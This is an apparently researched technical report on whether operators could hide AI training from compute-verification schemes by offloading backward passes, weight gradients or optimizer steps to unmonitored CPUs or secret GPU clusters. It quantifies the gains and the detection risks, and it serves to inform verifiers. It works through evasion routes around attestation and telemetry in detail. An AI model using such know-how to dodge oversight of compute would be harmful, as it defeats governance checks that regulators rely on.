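# Offloading Gradient Computation or Optimizer Steps to Ungoverned Processors

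## A training step, governed chips and the attested boundary

Compute verification means checking claims about how an organization uses its AI chips. Governments might one day agree to cap the size of training runs or report them to each other, but such an agreement is worth little unless each side can check whether the other complies. Most proposals rely on evidence from AI accelerators, the specialized chips that developers use to train large models. A governed chip is an accelerator whose use is monitored or attested under such a scheme. An ungoverned processor is one outside the scheme, such as the CPU in the same server or a gaming graphics card.

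A data center operator might try to exploit that division, because training does not have to run entirely on accelerators. Engineers routinely use offloading, which means moving data or computation from an accelerator to another processor or memory. The operator could offload the revealing parts of training to ungoverned processors, while the governed chips carry on with work that looks like ordinary use of a finished model. Whether this could succeed depends mostly on how much arithmetic and memory each part of training needs, and how much data has to move.

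### One training step

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training changes them a little at a time, often over hundreds of thousands of steps. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open guide to training on clusters of GPUs (the most common accelerators), divides a step on a single chip into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step. When many chips share the work, they must also average their gradients before the optimization step.

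In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were compared with the actual text. Using a finished model, called inference, requires only forward passes.

The backward pass starts from the loss and goes through the layers in reverse, computing a gradient for each parameter. The gradient gives how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Computing it requires the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the chip has to keep them in memory or recompute them.

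A large run splits each batch among many chips or groups of chips, and each group's backward pass computes gradients from its own share of the text. The groups then average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, so every group ends up with the same result. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), with the common ring method each of n devices sends and receives 2(n−1)/n times the size of the gradients, or nearly twice their size when n is large.

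The optimizer then changes the parameters. Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square for every parameter. It uses these averages, rather than the raw gradient alone, to set the size of each change. The averages are the optimizer state, and they have to be kept from one step to the next.

The forward and backward passes together take about 6N operations per token for a model of N parameters. Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of inputs A by a matrix of weights B to give C. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives about 2N operations across the model. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size, which adds about 4N. Aᵀ(∂L/∂C) is the gradient for the weights, and (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ is the gradient for the inputs, which the chip needs to continue the calculation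 into the previous layer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* sets out this derivation. The same count appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still calls it the usual convention.

The 6N figure omits attention, activation recomputation and the optimizer's arithmetic. Attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, adds computation that grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, gives this as 6 × sequence length × width × layers per token. Recomputing all the activations would add at most one more forward pass, or a third of 6N. The optimizer's arithmetic is negligible because Adam performs about a dozen operations per parameter once per step, while the forward and backward passes perform six per parameter for each of several million tokens.

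The optimizer uses a lot of memory. In mixed-precision training, chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers for speed, but the optimizer keeps 32-bit copies for accuracy. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted 16 bytes per parameter under Adam, which has become the standard figure.

### The reference run

The reference run, used as the worked example throughout, trains a dense model of 70 billion parameters, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. The model has 80 layers of width 8,192 and trains on 4 million tokens per step. The run uses 1,024 governed chips that each sustain 400 TFLOP/s (400 trillion operations per second).

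The model shape is that of Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, as tabulated in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). The batch size is the one Meta used at the start of training its larger 405-billion-parameter model. The speed of 400 TFLOP/s is about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak, in line with the 38 to 43% that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports for the 405B run.

The arithmetic per step is 6 × 70 billion × 4 million = 1.68×10^18 operations. The cluster performs 1,024 × 400 trillion = 4.1×10^17 operations per second, so a step takes 4.1 seconds. About 1.4 seconds of that go to the forward pass and 2.7 to the backward pass. (Attention over sequences of 4,096 tokens would add roughly 4%, which the example ignores.)

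The model state comes to 1,120 GB:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Some software also keeps the gradients in 32 bits, which *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* counts as raising the total to 1,400 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues include the master copy in the optimizer state, since the update reads and writes it together with Adam's two averages. That is why the optimizer state is often given as 12 bytes per parameter.

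The model state takes 1.1 GB per chip when spread evenly over 1,024 chips, and an H100 has 80 GB. A lack of memory therefore would not explain why an operator with this many chips moved the optimizer state elsewhere. Activations take far more memory. How To Scale Your Model gives a rule of thumb of about 20 stored values of 2 bytes each per token, per layer and per unit of width. At that rate, the reference run would produce about 105 TB of activations per step, or about 100 GB per chip. Engineers usually reduce this by recomputing some activations instead of storing them all.

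The reference run is modest by regulatory standards. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the run would need about 6 million steps, or 283 days, to reach. It would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that was rescinded in January 2025.

### What a verifier wants to learn

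The operator runs the data center and makes claims about its use. The verifier checks those claims, and may be a national regulator checking a company, or a foreign government or international body checking a state. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and influential design for this kind of verification, models the party under inspection as a "covert adversary": it may gain from breaking the rule, but breaks it only if it can still appear compliant. An operator that offloads work therefore has to finish the training run and also leave behind evidence that looks right.

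*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes the hardware operator, who controls all the software on the machines, from a cloud tenant, who only rents time on them. Offloading is mainly a concern with the hardware operator, because a tenant's host machines belong to the cloud provider, who can inspect them.

A verifier's most basic question is whether a governed chip is training or doing inference. Rahman and Tajdari treat this question as the fundamental one for governance, since some proposed agreements would restrict training but not inference. The next question is how many operations the training run used, because most rules set a threshold on the total. A verifier may also need to know which model the run produced and from what data, so that safety tests are applied to the right model.

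*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups these aims into two requirements, that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centers. The usual tool for known data centers is compute accounting. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

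Offloading would make this accounting inaccurate even if nothing were disguised. If the backward pass ran elsewhere, each step of the reference run would occupy the governed chips for 1.4 seconds instead of 4.1. A verifier who counted only operations on governed chips would record a third of the total, so a run of 10^25 operations would be recorded as 3.3×10^24.

### What attestation covers

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how it works on the H100. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware with a valid signature. It can then issue a signed report, which a protected environment on the server's CPU verifies. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's keys learns from the report that the chip is genuine and started with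 approved firmware. The attested boundary is the set of processors and memory that attestation covers.

An attestation report does not show what a computation is for. A governed chip can run approved software that takes in weights and sends out activations or gradients, and the report does not record what happens to those outputs afterwards. Ansari cites an assessment that attestation cannot currently verify workloads in detail unless someone inspects the customer's code or data directly. There is also no trustworthy record of past use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that commercial GPUs, including the H100, have no sealed log of their activity.

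The boundary is also narrow. Ansari reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs, the feature behind these reports, did not yet extend to work spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support it. Another gap lies between the accelerator and its host server's CPU and system memory. *WarpGuard* (2026) describes attacks on the way a CPU hands work to a GPU. These attacks change what the two do together without causing a deviation on either one, and existing attestation methods do not detect them. The paper's example is an intruder who must first break into a robot's control system, whereas an operator already owns the host and can program it at will. Reports from the governed chips could then all be accurate while a processor that no report covers computes the gradients.

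### What exists at the end of 2026

Much of this technology is not yet ready for use. Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness. Those available now include cloud billing records, physical inspection, coarse power monitoring, export controls and rules that oblige developers to report large runs. On-chip operation counting, attestation strong enough to resist a determined state, and cryptographic proof of how a model was produced still need research and development. The EU, the US and the UK relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that most of the approaches they reviewed would take years of work before they could be used, although inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology.

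The chip legislation closest to passing is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling that would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced AI chips are. Knowing a chip's location is useful, but it doesn't show a verifier what the chip computes. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense bill, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), which also notes that on-site audits are only one of several methods that would satisfy it. The semiconductor industry's association had called the mandates potentially infeasible, but Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a think-tank study of location verification,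 also treats it as a tool for enforcing export controls. Verification between the US and China remains a subject of study, and Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring its possibilities and limits in late November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

Laboratory work on recognizing training from outside the software has moved faster. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% accuracy using a GPU's built-in readings of power, temperature and utilization, but only 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Their method assumes hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying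 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a model only to permitted work, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded windows of prohibited training. But the monitor can miss later training if the operator secretly trains while the verifier records the permitted baseline. These systems are prototypes, and no agreement yet requires anyone to install them.

### Three grades of offloading

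Honest operators have good reason to offload. Accelerator memory is scarce and expensive, and a team that moves some of its data to the host can train a larger model than its chips could otherwise hold. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) presents Microsoft's ZeRO-Offload, which sends data and computation to the host CPU, as one of the standard tools for large models. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* lists host offload among the ordinary ways to reduce memory needs. A verifier who treated all offloading as a violation would therefore accuse many honest operators, and a rule requiring operators to declare offloading would be easier to defend.

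What matters for verification is how much of the training step leaves the governed chip, and here it helps to distinguish three grades.

- Memory only. The chip parks data such as optimizer state or activations in another memory and fetches it back when needed. All the arithmetic stays on the chip.
- Optimizer step. The chip computes the gradients and sends them out. Another processor holds the optimizer state, updates the weights and returns them. In the reference run that processor would look after 840 GB of master weights and Adam averages, but perform less than a millionth of the arithmetic.
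- Backward pass. The governed chip runs forward passes only, as it would in inference, and other processors compute the gradients. This moves two thirds of the arithmetic, 1.12×10^18 operations per step. The optimizer step would normally go too, since the gradients now arise outside the chip.

Memory-only offloading does little to help an evader, because the chip still performs every phase of training. It matters to the verifier mainly because it creates legitimate traffic between chip and host that might hide other transfers.

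### Five premises of the evasion argument

The claim that an operator could defeat verification by offloading rests on five separate premises.

1. The work that leaves the governed chip is the work that reveals training. The backward pass and the optimizer update are the obvious candidates, since Gargiulo and Kulp note that neither occurs in inference.
2. Other processors can do that work at a cost the operator will tolerate, in money and in time. An evasion that stretches a three-month run to several years may not be worth attempting.
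3. The transfers do not give the operation away. Weights, activations or gradients have to cross the boundary at every step, over the host link (the connection between accelerator and host) or over a network where the verifier may have installed a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints traffic.
4. Nobody checks the receiving processors. That holds for schemes that attest accelerators alone and fails once the verifier also inspects the hosts.
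5. The operator can obtain enough ungoverned processors. Shavit accepted that unmonitored chips put a lower limit on the size of training run that his system could reliably detect. How high that limit lies depends on which processors the rules leave out.

All five must hold at once for the same grade of offloading, which is harder than meeting them one at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update is the most distinctive feature of training, because memory bandwidth limits its speed and the chip's power draw dips while it runs. The update is also the phase that takes the least arithmetic to move. But an operator who moved only the update would leave the whole backward pass on the governed chip. The backward pass takes twice the arithmetic and energy of the forward pass, and this physical constraint is why Rahman and Tajdari are confident that evaders cannot easily hide. Moving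 the backward pass as well would remove both features from the governed chip, but the operator would need other hardware to perform 1.12×10^18 operations every step. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested all kept every phase of training on the monitored chip, so their detection rates do not establish how detectable either kind of offloading would be.

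## Moving the backward pass to other processors

Hardware that can take over the backward pass is already most of a training cluster, which limits how much the governed chips can add.

### Why the backward pass costs twice the forward pass

The forward pass takes 2N operations and the backward pass 4N because each weight matrix requires three products of equal size, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For one token, the forward pass multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to get z = Wx, and a simple function turns z into the input of the next layer. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds 67 million weights, and the product takes 134 million operations, two per weight.

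The backward pass reaches this layer with the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying that by the slope of the simple function gives g = ∂L/∂z, at negligible cost. Two matrix products follow, which *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on scheduling training across many chips, gives in compact form:

- The gradient for the layer's input is ∂L/∂x = Wᵀg.
- The gradient for the layer's weights is ∂L/∂W = gxᵀ.

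Computing Wᵀg uses every weight once more. Computing gxᵀ produces one number per weight, which the chip adds to a running total over all the tokens in the batch. Each product therefore takes another 134 million operations.

Attention makes the split slightly uneven. It multiplies activations by other activations, with no weights involved, so both of its backward products are gradients for activations. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan et al., 2024) gives formulas for a layer like those of GPT-3. At the reference run's width, with sequences of 4,096 tokens, the formulas put 33% of the arithmetic in the forward pass, 36% in the input gradients and 31% in the weight gradients. The backward pass still takes exactly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

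The backward pass's share of running time only roughly matches its share of the arithmetic. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports that one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model took 7.7 milliseconds forward and 11.9 milliseconds backward. The backward pass took 61% of the time, compared with 67% of the arithmetic, probably because the software overlaps some communication with the weight-gradient computation and has no similar computation to overlap it with in the forward pass.

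### The capacity bound

Suppose the ungoverned processors sustain U operations per second and run every backward pass for a model of N parameters at r tokens per second. The backward pass takes 4N operations per token, so U must be at least 4Nr. A full training step takes 6N per token. The same processors could therefore do the whole training alone at U/6N, which is two thirds of r. Bringing in the governed chips raises the speed from two thirds of r to r, a gain of at most 50%. (With the times that Korthikanti and colleagues measured, the gain would be 65%.)

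In the reference run, governed chips that did only forward passes would finish those for one step in 1.4 seconds. To finish the backward passes in the same time, the ungoverned processors would need as much computing power as 2,048 governed chips, twice the number the operator has declared. Those processors could run the entire step on their own in 2.05 seconds.

Even the 50% assumes both groups work at the same time. The backward pass for a piece of text cannot start until its forward pass has finished, and the next step's forward passes need the updated weights. If the two groups took turns, a step would last 2.7 seconds, which is slower than leaving the governed chips out. Cutting the batch into ten pieces and overlapping them would shorten the step to 1.5 seconds, a gain of 36%.

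Overlap matters much less when the ungoverned group is small, which is more plausible for a cheater. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying inference, supposes that a developer might conceal around 5% of its compute in secret data centers. If the 1,024 governed chips are the other 95%, the operator has 54 hidden chips. Alone, the hidden chips would need 14.7 years to reach 10^25 operations. If the governed chips did every forward pass, the hidden chips would still need at least 9.8 years. The forward passes would occupy the equivalent of only 27 governed chips, and the other 997 could not help. The essay also says that intelligence agencies have historically estimated hidden assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15%. If 15% of the chips were hidden, these times would fall to 4.4 and 2.9 years.

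In ordinary pretraining, the scarce hidden chips do most of the arithmetic, whereas in reinforcement learning, declared chips can do much of the work by generating text.

The host CPUs that come with the governed chips are too slow to replace hidden accelerators for the backward pass. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) keeps the forward and backward passes on the GPU because the work in each grows with model size times batch size, and a CPU is several orders of magnitude slower than a GPU. The work in the weight update grows only with model size, so a CPU can handle it. The backward pass has to go to graphics cards or other accelerators, and the method depends on how many of those the operator can obtain.

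### Moving only the weight gradients

The operator could keep the input gradients on the governed chips and offload only the weight gradients, which are one third of the work. The ungoverned processors would then do 2N operations per token instead of the 6N needed to train alone, so using the governed chips could triple the training speed. For the operator with 54 hidden chips, the time to reach 10^25 operations falls to 4.9 years.

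The timing would also be flexible. Qi and colleagues found that a chip can compute a layer's weight gradients at any point after that layer's input gradients, and they used this flexibility to fill idle time in ordinary training. A remote processor could likewise work through a backlog, as long as it finished before the optimizer's update.

However, the governed chips would still be recognizably training. They would run through the layers forward and then in reverse, with about as much arithmetic in each direction, whereas inference only runs forward. To get the better speed, the operator would have given up most of its ability to disguise training as inference.

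This version also needs almost as much data as moving the whole backward pass. The remote processor needs x and g for every weight matrix in every layer. Qi and colleagues count 32 bytes of data kept for the weight gradients per token, per layer and per unit of width, compared with 34 bytes plus a term for attention for the input gradients. To compute x and g itself, the remote processor would have to run the forward pass and the chain of input gradients, which is all the rest of the step.

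### Receiving the activations or recomputing them

Moving the whole backward pass raises a similar problem, because it needs the activations from the forward pass. The ungoverned processors can either receive all the activations from the governed chips or receive only each layer's input and recompute the rest. Sending all of them requires a very large transfer at every step. Korthikanti and colleagues calculate that a layer's activations take at least 34 bytes per token per unit of width, while its input takes only 2.

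Recomputation cuts the transfer by a factor of 17 or more, but it repeats the forward pass. The ungoverned processors then do 2N operations per token to recover the activations and 4N for the gradients, for a total of 6N, which is as many as they would do if they trained the model without any help. Korthikanti and colleagues found that a backward pass with full recomputation took 19.5 milliseconds per layer, almost the same as the 19.6 milliseconds for an ordinary forward and backward pass together.

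An operator who recomputes everything has little reason to send the layer inputs, because the ungoverned processors could compute them from the text. The governed chips would then contribute almost nothing, and the verifier would be facing an ordinary secret training cluster.

The governed chips can also send complete activations for only a fraction a of the layers. The ungoverned processors then do (6 − 2a)N operations per token, and their speed relative to training alone is 6/(6 − 2a). Sending complete activations for half the layers gives a 20% gain.

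| Work on the ungoverned processors | Operations per token | Speed relative to training alone | Time to 10^25 operations with 54 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire step | 6N | 1 | 14.7 years |
| Backward pass, recomputing all layers | 6N | 1 | 14.7 years |
| Backward pass, recomputing half the layers | 5N | 1.2 | 12.2 years |
| Backward pass, receiving all activations | 4N | 1.5 | 9.8 years |
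| Weight gradients only | 2N | 3 | 4.9 years |

Some activations take much less arithmetic to recompute than others, which makes the dilemma somewhat less severe. In GPT-3, the intermediate results inside attention made up 70% of the stored activations, and Korthikanti and colleagues could recompute them with only 2.7% more arithmetic. The 34 bytes are what remains after that saving. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that recomputing other steps that need little arithmetic, such as normalization, within the layers of DeepSeek-V3 removed 42 of the 131 GB of activations on each chip. An operator could use such methods to shrink the transfer by perhaps a third or a half. Much of the rest is the output of the large matrix products, and recovering it means doing those products again.

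### Operators short of memory

The capacity bound counts only arithmetic and assumes that the ungoverned processors have enough memory to train alone. An operator might have many fast graphics cards with too little memory for a 70-billion-parameter model. In that case the governed chips might be worth more than 50%, because the operator could not train the model without them.

Recent software has made this much less likely. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one Nvidia H200 GPU by keeping the weights and optimizer state in the server's 1.5 TB of system memory. The GPU fetches one layer's weights at a time, uses them and discards them. In the backward pass, it fetches them again, recomputes a block of layers from a saved checkpoint and sends the gradients to system memory, where the CPU updates the weights. A layer of the reference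 run has about 875 million parameters, so its 16-bit weights take 1.75 GB, which fits easily on a gaming card. *Horizon-LM* (2026) describes a similar system and concludes that system memory, not GPU memory, limits the size of model that a single server can train. By Yuan and colleagues' figures, system memory costs roughly 25% to 60% as much per gigabyte as the memory on an H200.

These systems solve the memory problem but add no arithmetic capacity. Yuan and colleagues sustained over 250 TFLOP/s with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a single GPU would need almost two hours for one step of the reference run. They designed the system for fine-tuning and other post-training work, which needs far less computation than pretraining.

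Recomputation raises the bound from 50% to 100%: the governed chips could at most double the training speed of an operator whose processors have to recompute every layer. Such a processor does 8N operations per token when it trains alone. If the governed chips send it the layer inputs, it can skip its first forward pass, which cuts its work to 6N and makes it 33% faster. If they send every activation, its work drops to 4N and its speed doubles.

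That doubling occurs only if the operator has very little memory and a very fast connection, which is an odd combination. Korthikanti and colleagues' selective method, which recomputes only the attention results, added 7% to the time per layer, compared with 39% for full recomputation. An operator with enough memory for the selective method would be back near the 50% bound, and adding system memory is probably easier than moving complete activations between sites.

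### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, according to Nvidia's report. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the amount of arithmetic is proportional to the 37 billion. The backward pass is still two thirds of that arithmetic, and the capacity bound is the same.

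But models can now have many more parameters for the same number of training operations. The backward pass for DeepSeek-V3 takes about half as many operations per token as that of the reference run, although the model has nearly ten times as many parameters. A threshold on total operations doesn't account for this difference, whether or not anyone offloads. DeepSeek-V3 also needs more memory than the reference run, because training must store weights and optimizer state even for the experts that a given token doesn't use. At 16 bytes per parameter, the total is about 11 TB.

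Communication can also change the bound. Chips that hold different experts have to exchange tokens in every expert layer, the same number of times in the forward pass as in the backward pass. Before optimization, these exchanges could take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. If that time divides evenly between the passes, the backward pass takes only 57% of the total, and moving the forward pass to governed chips could increase speed by 76%. Nvidia's engineers cut exposed communication to below 5%, which returns the possible speed increase to about 52%. Recomputing an expert layer repeats its exchanges as well as its arithmetic, so operators with slow networks have even more reason to want the activations sent to them.

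### The best case for the route

The most likely user is an operator with a small secret data center and a large monitored one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that such violators will want to use the monitored clusters too, because most of the compute is there. If a fast connection links the two sites, the governed chips can run the forward passes, which look broadly like an inference service reading long prompts. The secret site runs the backward passes, so it uses the extra energy that Rahman and Tajdari rely on to detect them. Moving activations off a chip is also normal engineering. Nvidia's engineers reduced GPU memory use by 10 to 18% by storing some activations in system memory, and lost only 1.6 to 2% in speed. Splitting the work between the sites might shorten a secret run from a year to eight months, or to six if the hidden processors were badly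 short of memory.

That is a real gain, but the operator wanted to use the monitored cluster for large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives an example in which violators do restricted research on their secret chips and large-scale training on the monitored ones, because training needs the most compute. Offloading the backward pass moves two thirds of that training compute back to the secret chips.

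A verifier can allow for the effect fairly simply, by raising Shavit's lower limit on the size of the runs that monitoring can reliably detect. If it believes that hidden chips could perform 10^24 operations in a year, it should assume that they could complete a run of 1.5×10^24 with help from governed chips, or 2×10^24 if they would otherwise have to recompute everything. Estimates of how many chips are hidden could easily be wrong by more than this correction.

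The operator also takes on a new risk of detection. A secret cluster that trains alone exchanges nothing with the declared data center. To gain the 50%, the operator has to connect the two and, at every step, send activations one way and updated weights the other, past any network taps the verifier has installed. An operator who cares most about avoiding detection would probably accept the slower run.

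## Moving optimizer state and weight updates to the host

The CPUs in the same servers as the governed chips can run the optimizer step, so moving it doesn't require a hidden cluster. Engineers have trained models this way since 2021, and on recent hardware they can do so without slowing training. But almost all of the training still happens on the governed chips.

### The optimizer's share of the work

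To adjust each weight, Adam divides one of its running averages by the square root of the other. The whole update takes about 12 operations per parameter, or 12 × 70 billion = 8.4×10^11 operations per step in the reference run. The forward and backward passes take 1.68×10^18, roughly two million times as many.

Model size cancels out of that fraction. With N parameters and T tokens per step, the optimizer performs 12N operations and the passes perform 6NT, so the ratio is 2/T. A batch of 4 million tokens gives one two-millionth for a model of any size. The update runs once per step on the averaged gradient, which holds one number per parameter however many tokens were averaged, so doubling the batch doubles the work of the passes without adding any to the update.

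Memory bandwidth limits the update more than arithmetic does. For each parameter, Adam reads four 32-bit numbers (the gradient, the master weight and the two averages) and writes three back, 28 bytes in total. In *SuperOffload*, Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) found that an optimized version of Adam took 0.608 seconds to update 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's Grace CPU. That is about 370 GB per second, or three quarters of the CPU's memory bandwidth, but only about 5% of its peak arithmetic speed.

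The optimizer step suits a CPU well. Nvidia's GH200 combines a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU in one package. By Lian and colleagues' figures, the GPU does arithmetic 330 times as fast as the CPU, but its memory is only eight times as fast.

### Where ZeRO-Offload divides the step

*ZeRO-Offload* represents a training step as a graph. The nodes are computations and the blocks of data they use (the 16-bit weights, the gradients, the 32-bit master weights and Adam's two averages). Each edge is labeled with the number of bytes that move along it per step. An offloading scheme splits the graph into two parts, one on the GPU and one on the CPU.

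The forward and backward passes have to stay on the GPU because a CPU is far too slow for them. Most of the other placements depend on how much data has to move between the two processors. The passes use the weights to compute gradients, and the update uses the gradients to compute new weights for the next passes. Because this is a loop, splitting it between the GPU and CPU cuts at least two connections. The lightest connections carry 2 bytes per parameter, so each step moves at least 4 bytes per parameter, or 280 GB for the reference run. To reach that minimum, the 32-bit master weights and averages have to be stored with the update, because separating any of them from it means moving 32-bit numbers, which raises the total to at least 6 bytes. The 16-bit weights have to be stored with the passes, which read them once going forward and again going backward.

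That leaves the 16-bit gradients and the update, which are placed to free as much GPU memory as possible. Moving only the gradients to the CPU reduces the GPU's share of the model state from 16 bytes per parameter to 14, while moving the update as well reduces it to 2.

The CPU therefore holds the gradients, the master weights and the averages, and performs the update. The GPU keeps the 16-bit weights and runs the forward and backward passes. An earlier system called L2L left the update on the GPU and fetched each layer's data when needed. It moved 28 bytes per parameter per step, seven times as much as this design.

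### The order of transfers

One step with ZeRO-Offload runs as follows.

1. The GPUs run the forward pass with weights they already hold. No model state crosses the host link.
2. In the backward pass, gradients become available layer by layer, starting with the last layer. The GPUs average them among themselves, and each GPU sends the host its own share while it continues with the earlier layers.
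3. Once all the gradients have arrived, the CPU updates the master weights and the averages.
4. The CPU rounds the new weights to 16 bits and copies them to the GPUs in pieces, sending one piece while it computes the next.
5. The GPUs exchange their shares of the new weights, and the next forward pass begins.

The total traffic between GPUs and hosts stays the same regardless of the number of GPUs, because each GPU sends only its share. Each added server also adds CPUs, which makes the update faster.

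The GPUs are idle while the CPU finishes its update. *ZeRO-Offload* reduces this waiting time partly by using a faster version of Adam, which processes many numbers with each instruction and uses all the CPU's cores. In the paper's tests, this version updated 10 billion parameters in 2.6 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds for the standard PyTorch version on the same CPU and 1.0 second on a GPU.

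The other is the one-step delayed update. The GPUs start the next step while the CPU is still applying the previous step's gradients, so each forward pass uses weights that are one update out of date. Gradients change quickly at the start of training, so the delay begins only after the first few dozen steps. With a small batch of 8 sequences, the delay raised throughput by 12 to 59%. In a GPT-2 pretraining run of 100,000 steps, the loss fell slightly more slowly at first but caught up after about 5,000 steps. A fine-tuned BERT model reached the same final score with and without the delay. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are only weak evidence about a 70-billion-parameter run.

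### From ZeRO-Offload to Deep Optimizer States

ZeRO-Offload was designed to train large models on few GPUs. With it, a single Nvidia V100 with 32 GB of memory could train a model of up to 13 billion parameters, while ordinary PyTorch ran out of memory above 1.4 billion. A server with 16 V100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model, the size of the reference run, at over 30 TFLOP/s per GPU.

Larger clusters gained much less from offloading. *ZeRO-Offload* compares its method with ZeRO-2, which divides gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs without using the host. On a 10-billion-parameter model, ZeRO-2 ran out of memory with 16 or fewer GPUs and was slightly slower with 32. It was faster with 64 and 128, because the GPUs had enough combined memory that offloading only added transfers.

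The next systems supported even larger models but ran more slowly. ZeRO-3 Offload also divides the working weights among the GPUs, and ZeRO-Infinity can keep the weights in host memory or on solid-state drives. When Lian and colleagues ran ZeRO-Infinity on a GH200, it stayed below 50 TFLOP/s because it moved data in pieces too small to make good use of the fast link.

In *Deep Optimizer States*, Maurya, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured how much slower the update was on CPUs than on GPUs. The four H100 GPUs in their server could update about 100 billion parameters per second. Its host CPUs could update about 8 billion per second and copy the results back at 12 billion per second, so updating and copying together was about 20 times slower than updating on the GPUs.

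They solved this by moving part of the update back to the GPUs. GPU memory fills with activations during the forward pass and empties during the backward pass, so the GPUs have spare memory when the update begins. While the CPU updates one group of parameters, the GPU fetches the optimizer state for another group, updates it and sends it back. On this server, updating every second group on the GPUs worked best.

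### Current systems

The GH200 removes much of the transfer problem because its CPU and GPU share a 900 GB/s link, about 14 times as fast as the PCIe 4.0 link in a typical A100 server. Even so, Lian and colleagues found that ZeRO-Offload left the GPU idle for 40 to 50% of each step.

One cause is gradient clipping. If the whole gradient is too large, training software scales all of it down, so the CPU normally waits for the last part to arrive before it starts updating. SuperOffload instead updates each group of parameters as the gradients come in, checks the total size afterwards, and undoes and repeats the update if the check fails. In a test with a 175-billion-parameter model, it had to repeat an update 93 times between steps 1,000 and 80,000. Unlike the one-step delay, this method doesn't make the model train on outdated weights.

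SuperOffload also keeps the optimizer state for the last few groups of parameters on the GPU. These are the first layers of the model. Their gradients arrive last, and the next forward pass uses their weights first, so updating them on the CPU would delay that pass.

With these changes, offloading can be faster than keeping everything on the GPU, because the freed memory can hold activations that the GPU would otherwise recompute, and the CPU does its work during the backward pass. Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips*, used SuperOffload on the German supercomputer JUPITER with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They report that throughput rose by roughly 5 to 10% and that the same training used up to 9 to 14% less energy. They ran each model on the fewest servers that could hold it, the setup in which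 offloading helps most.

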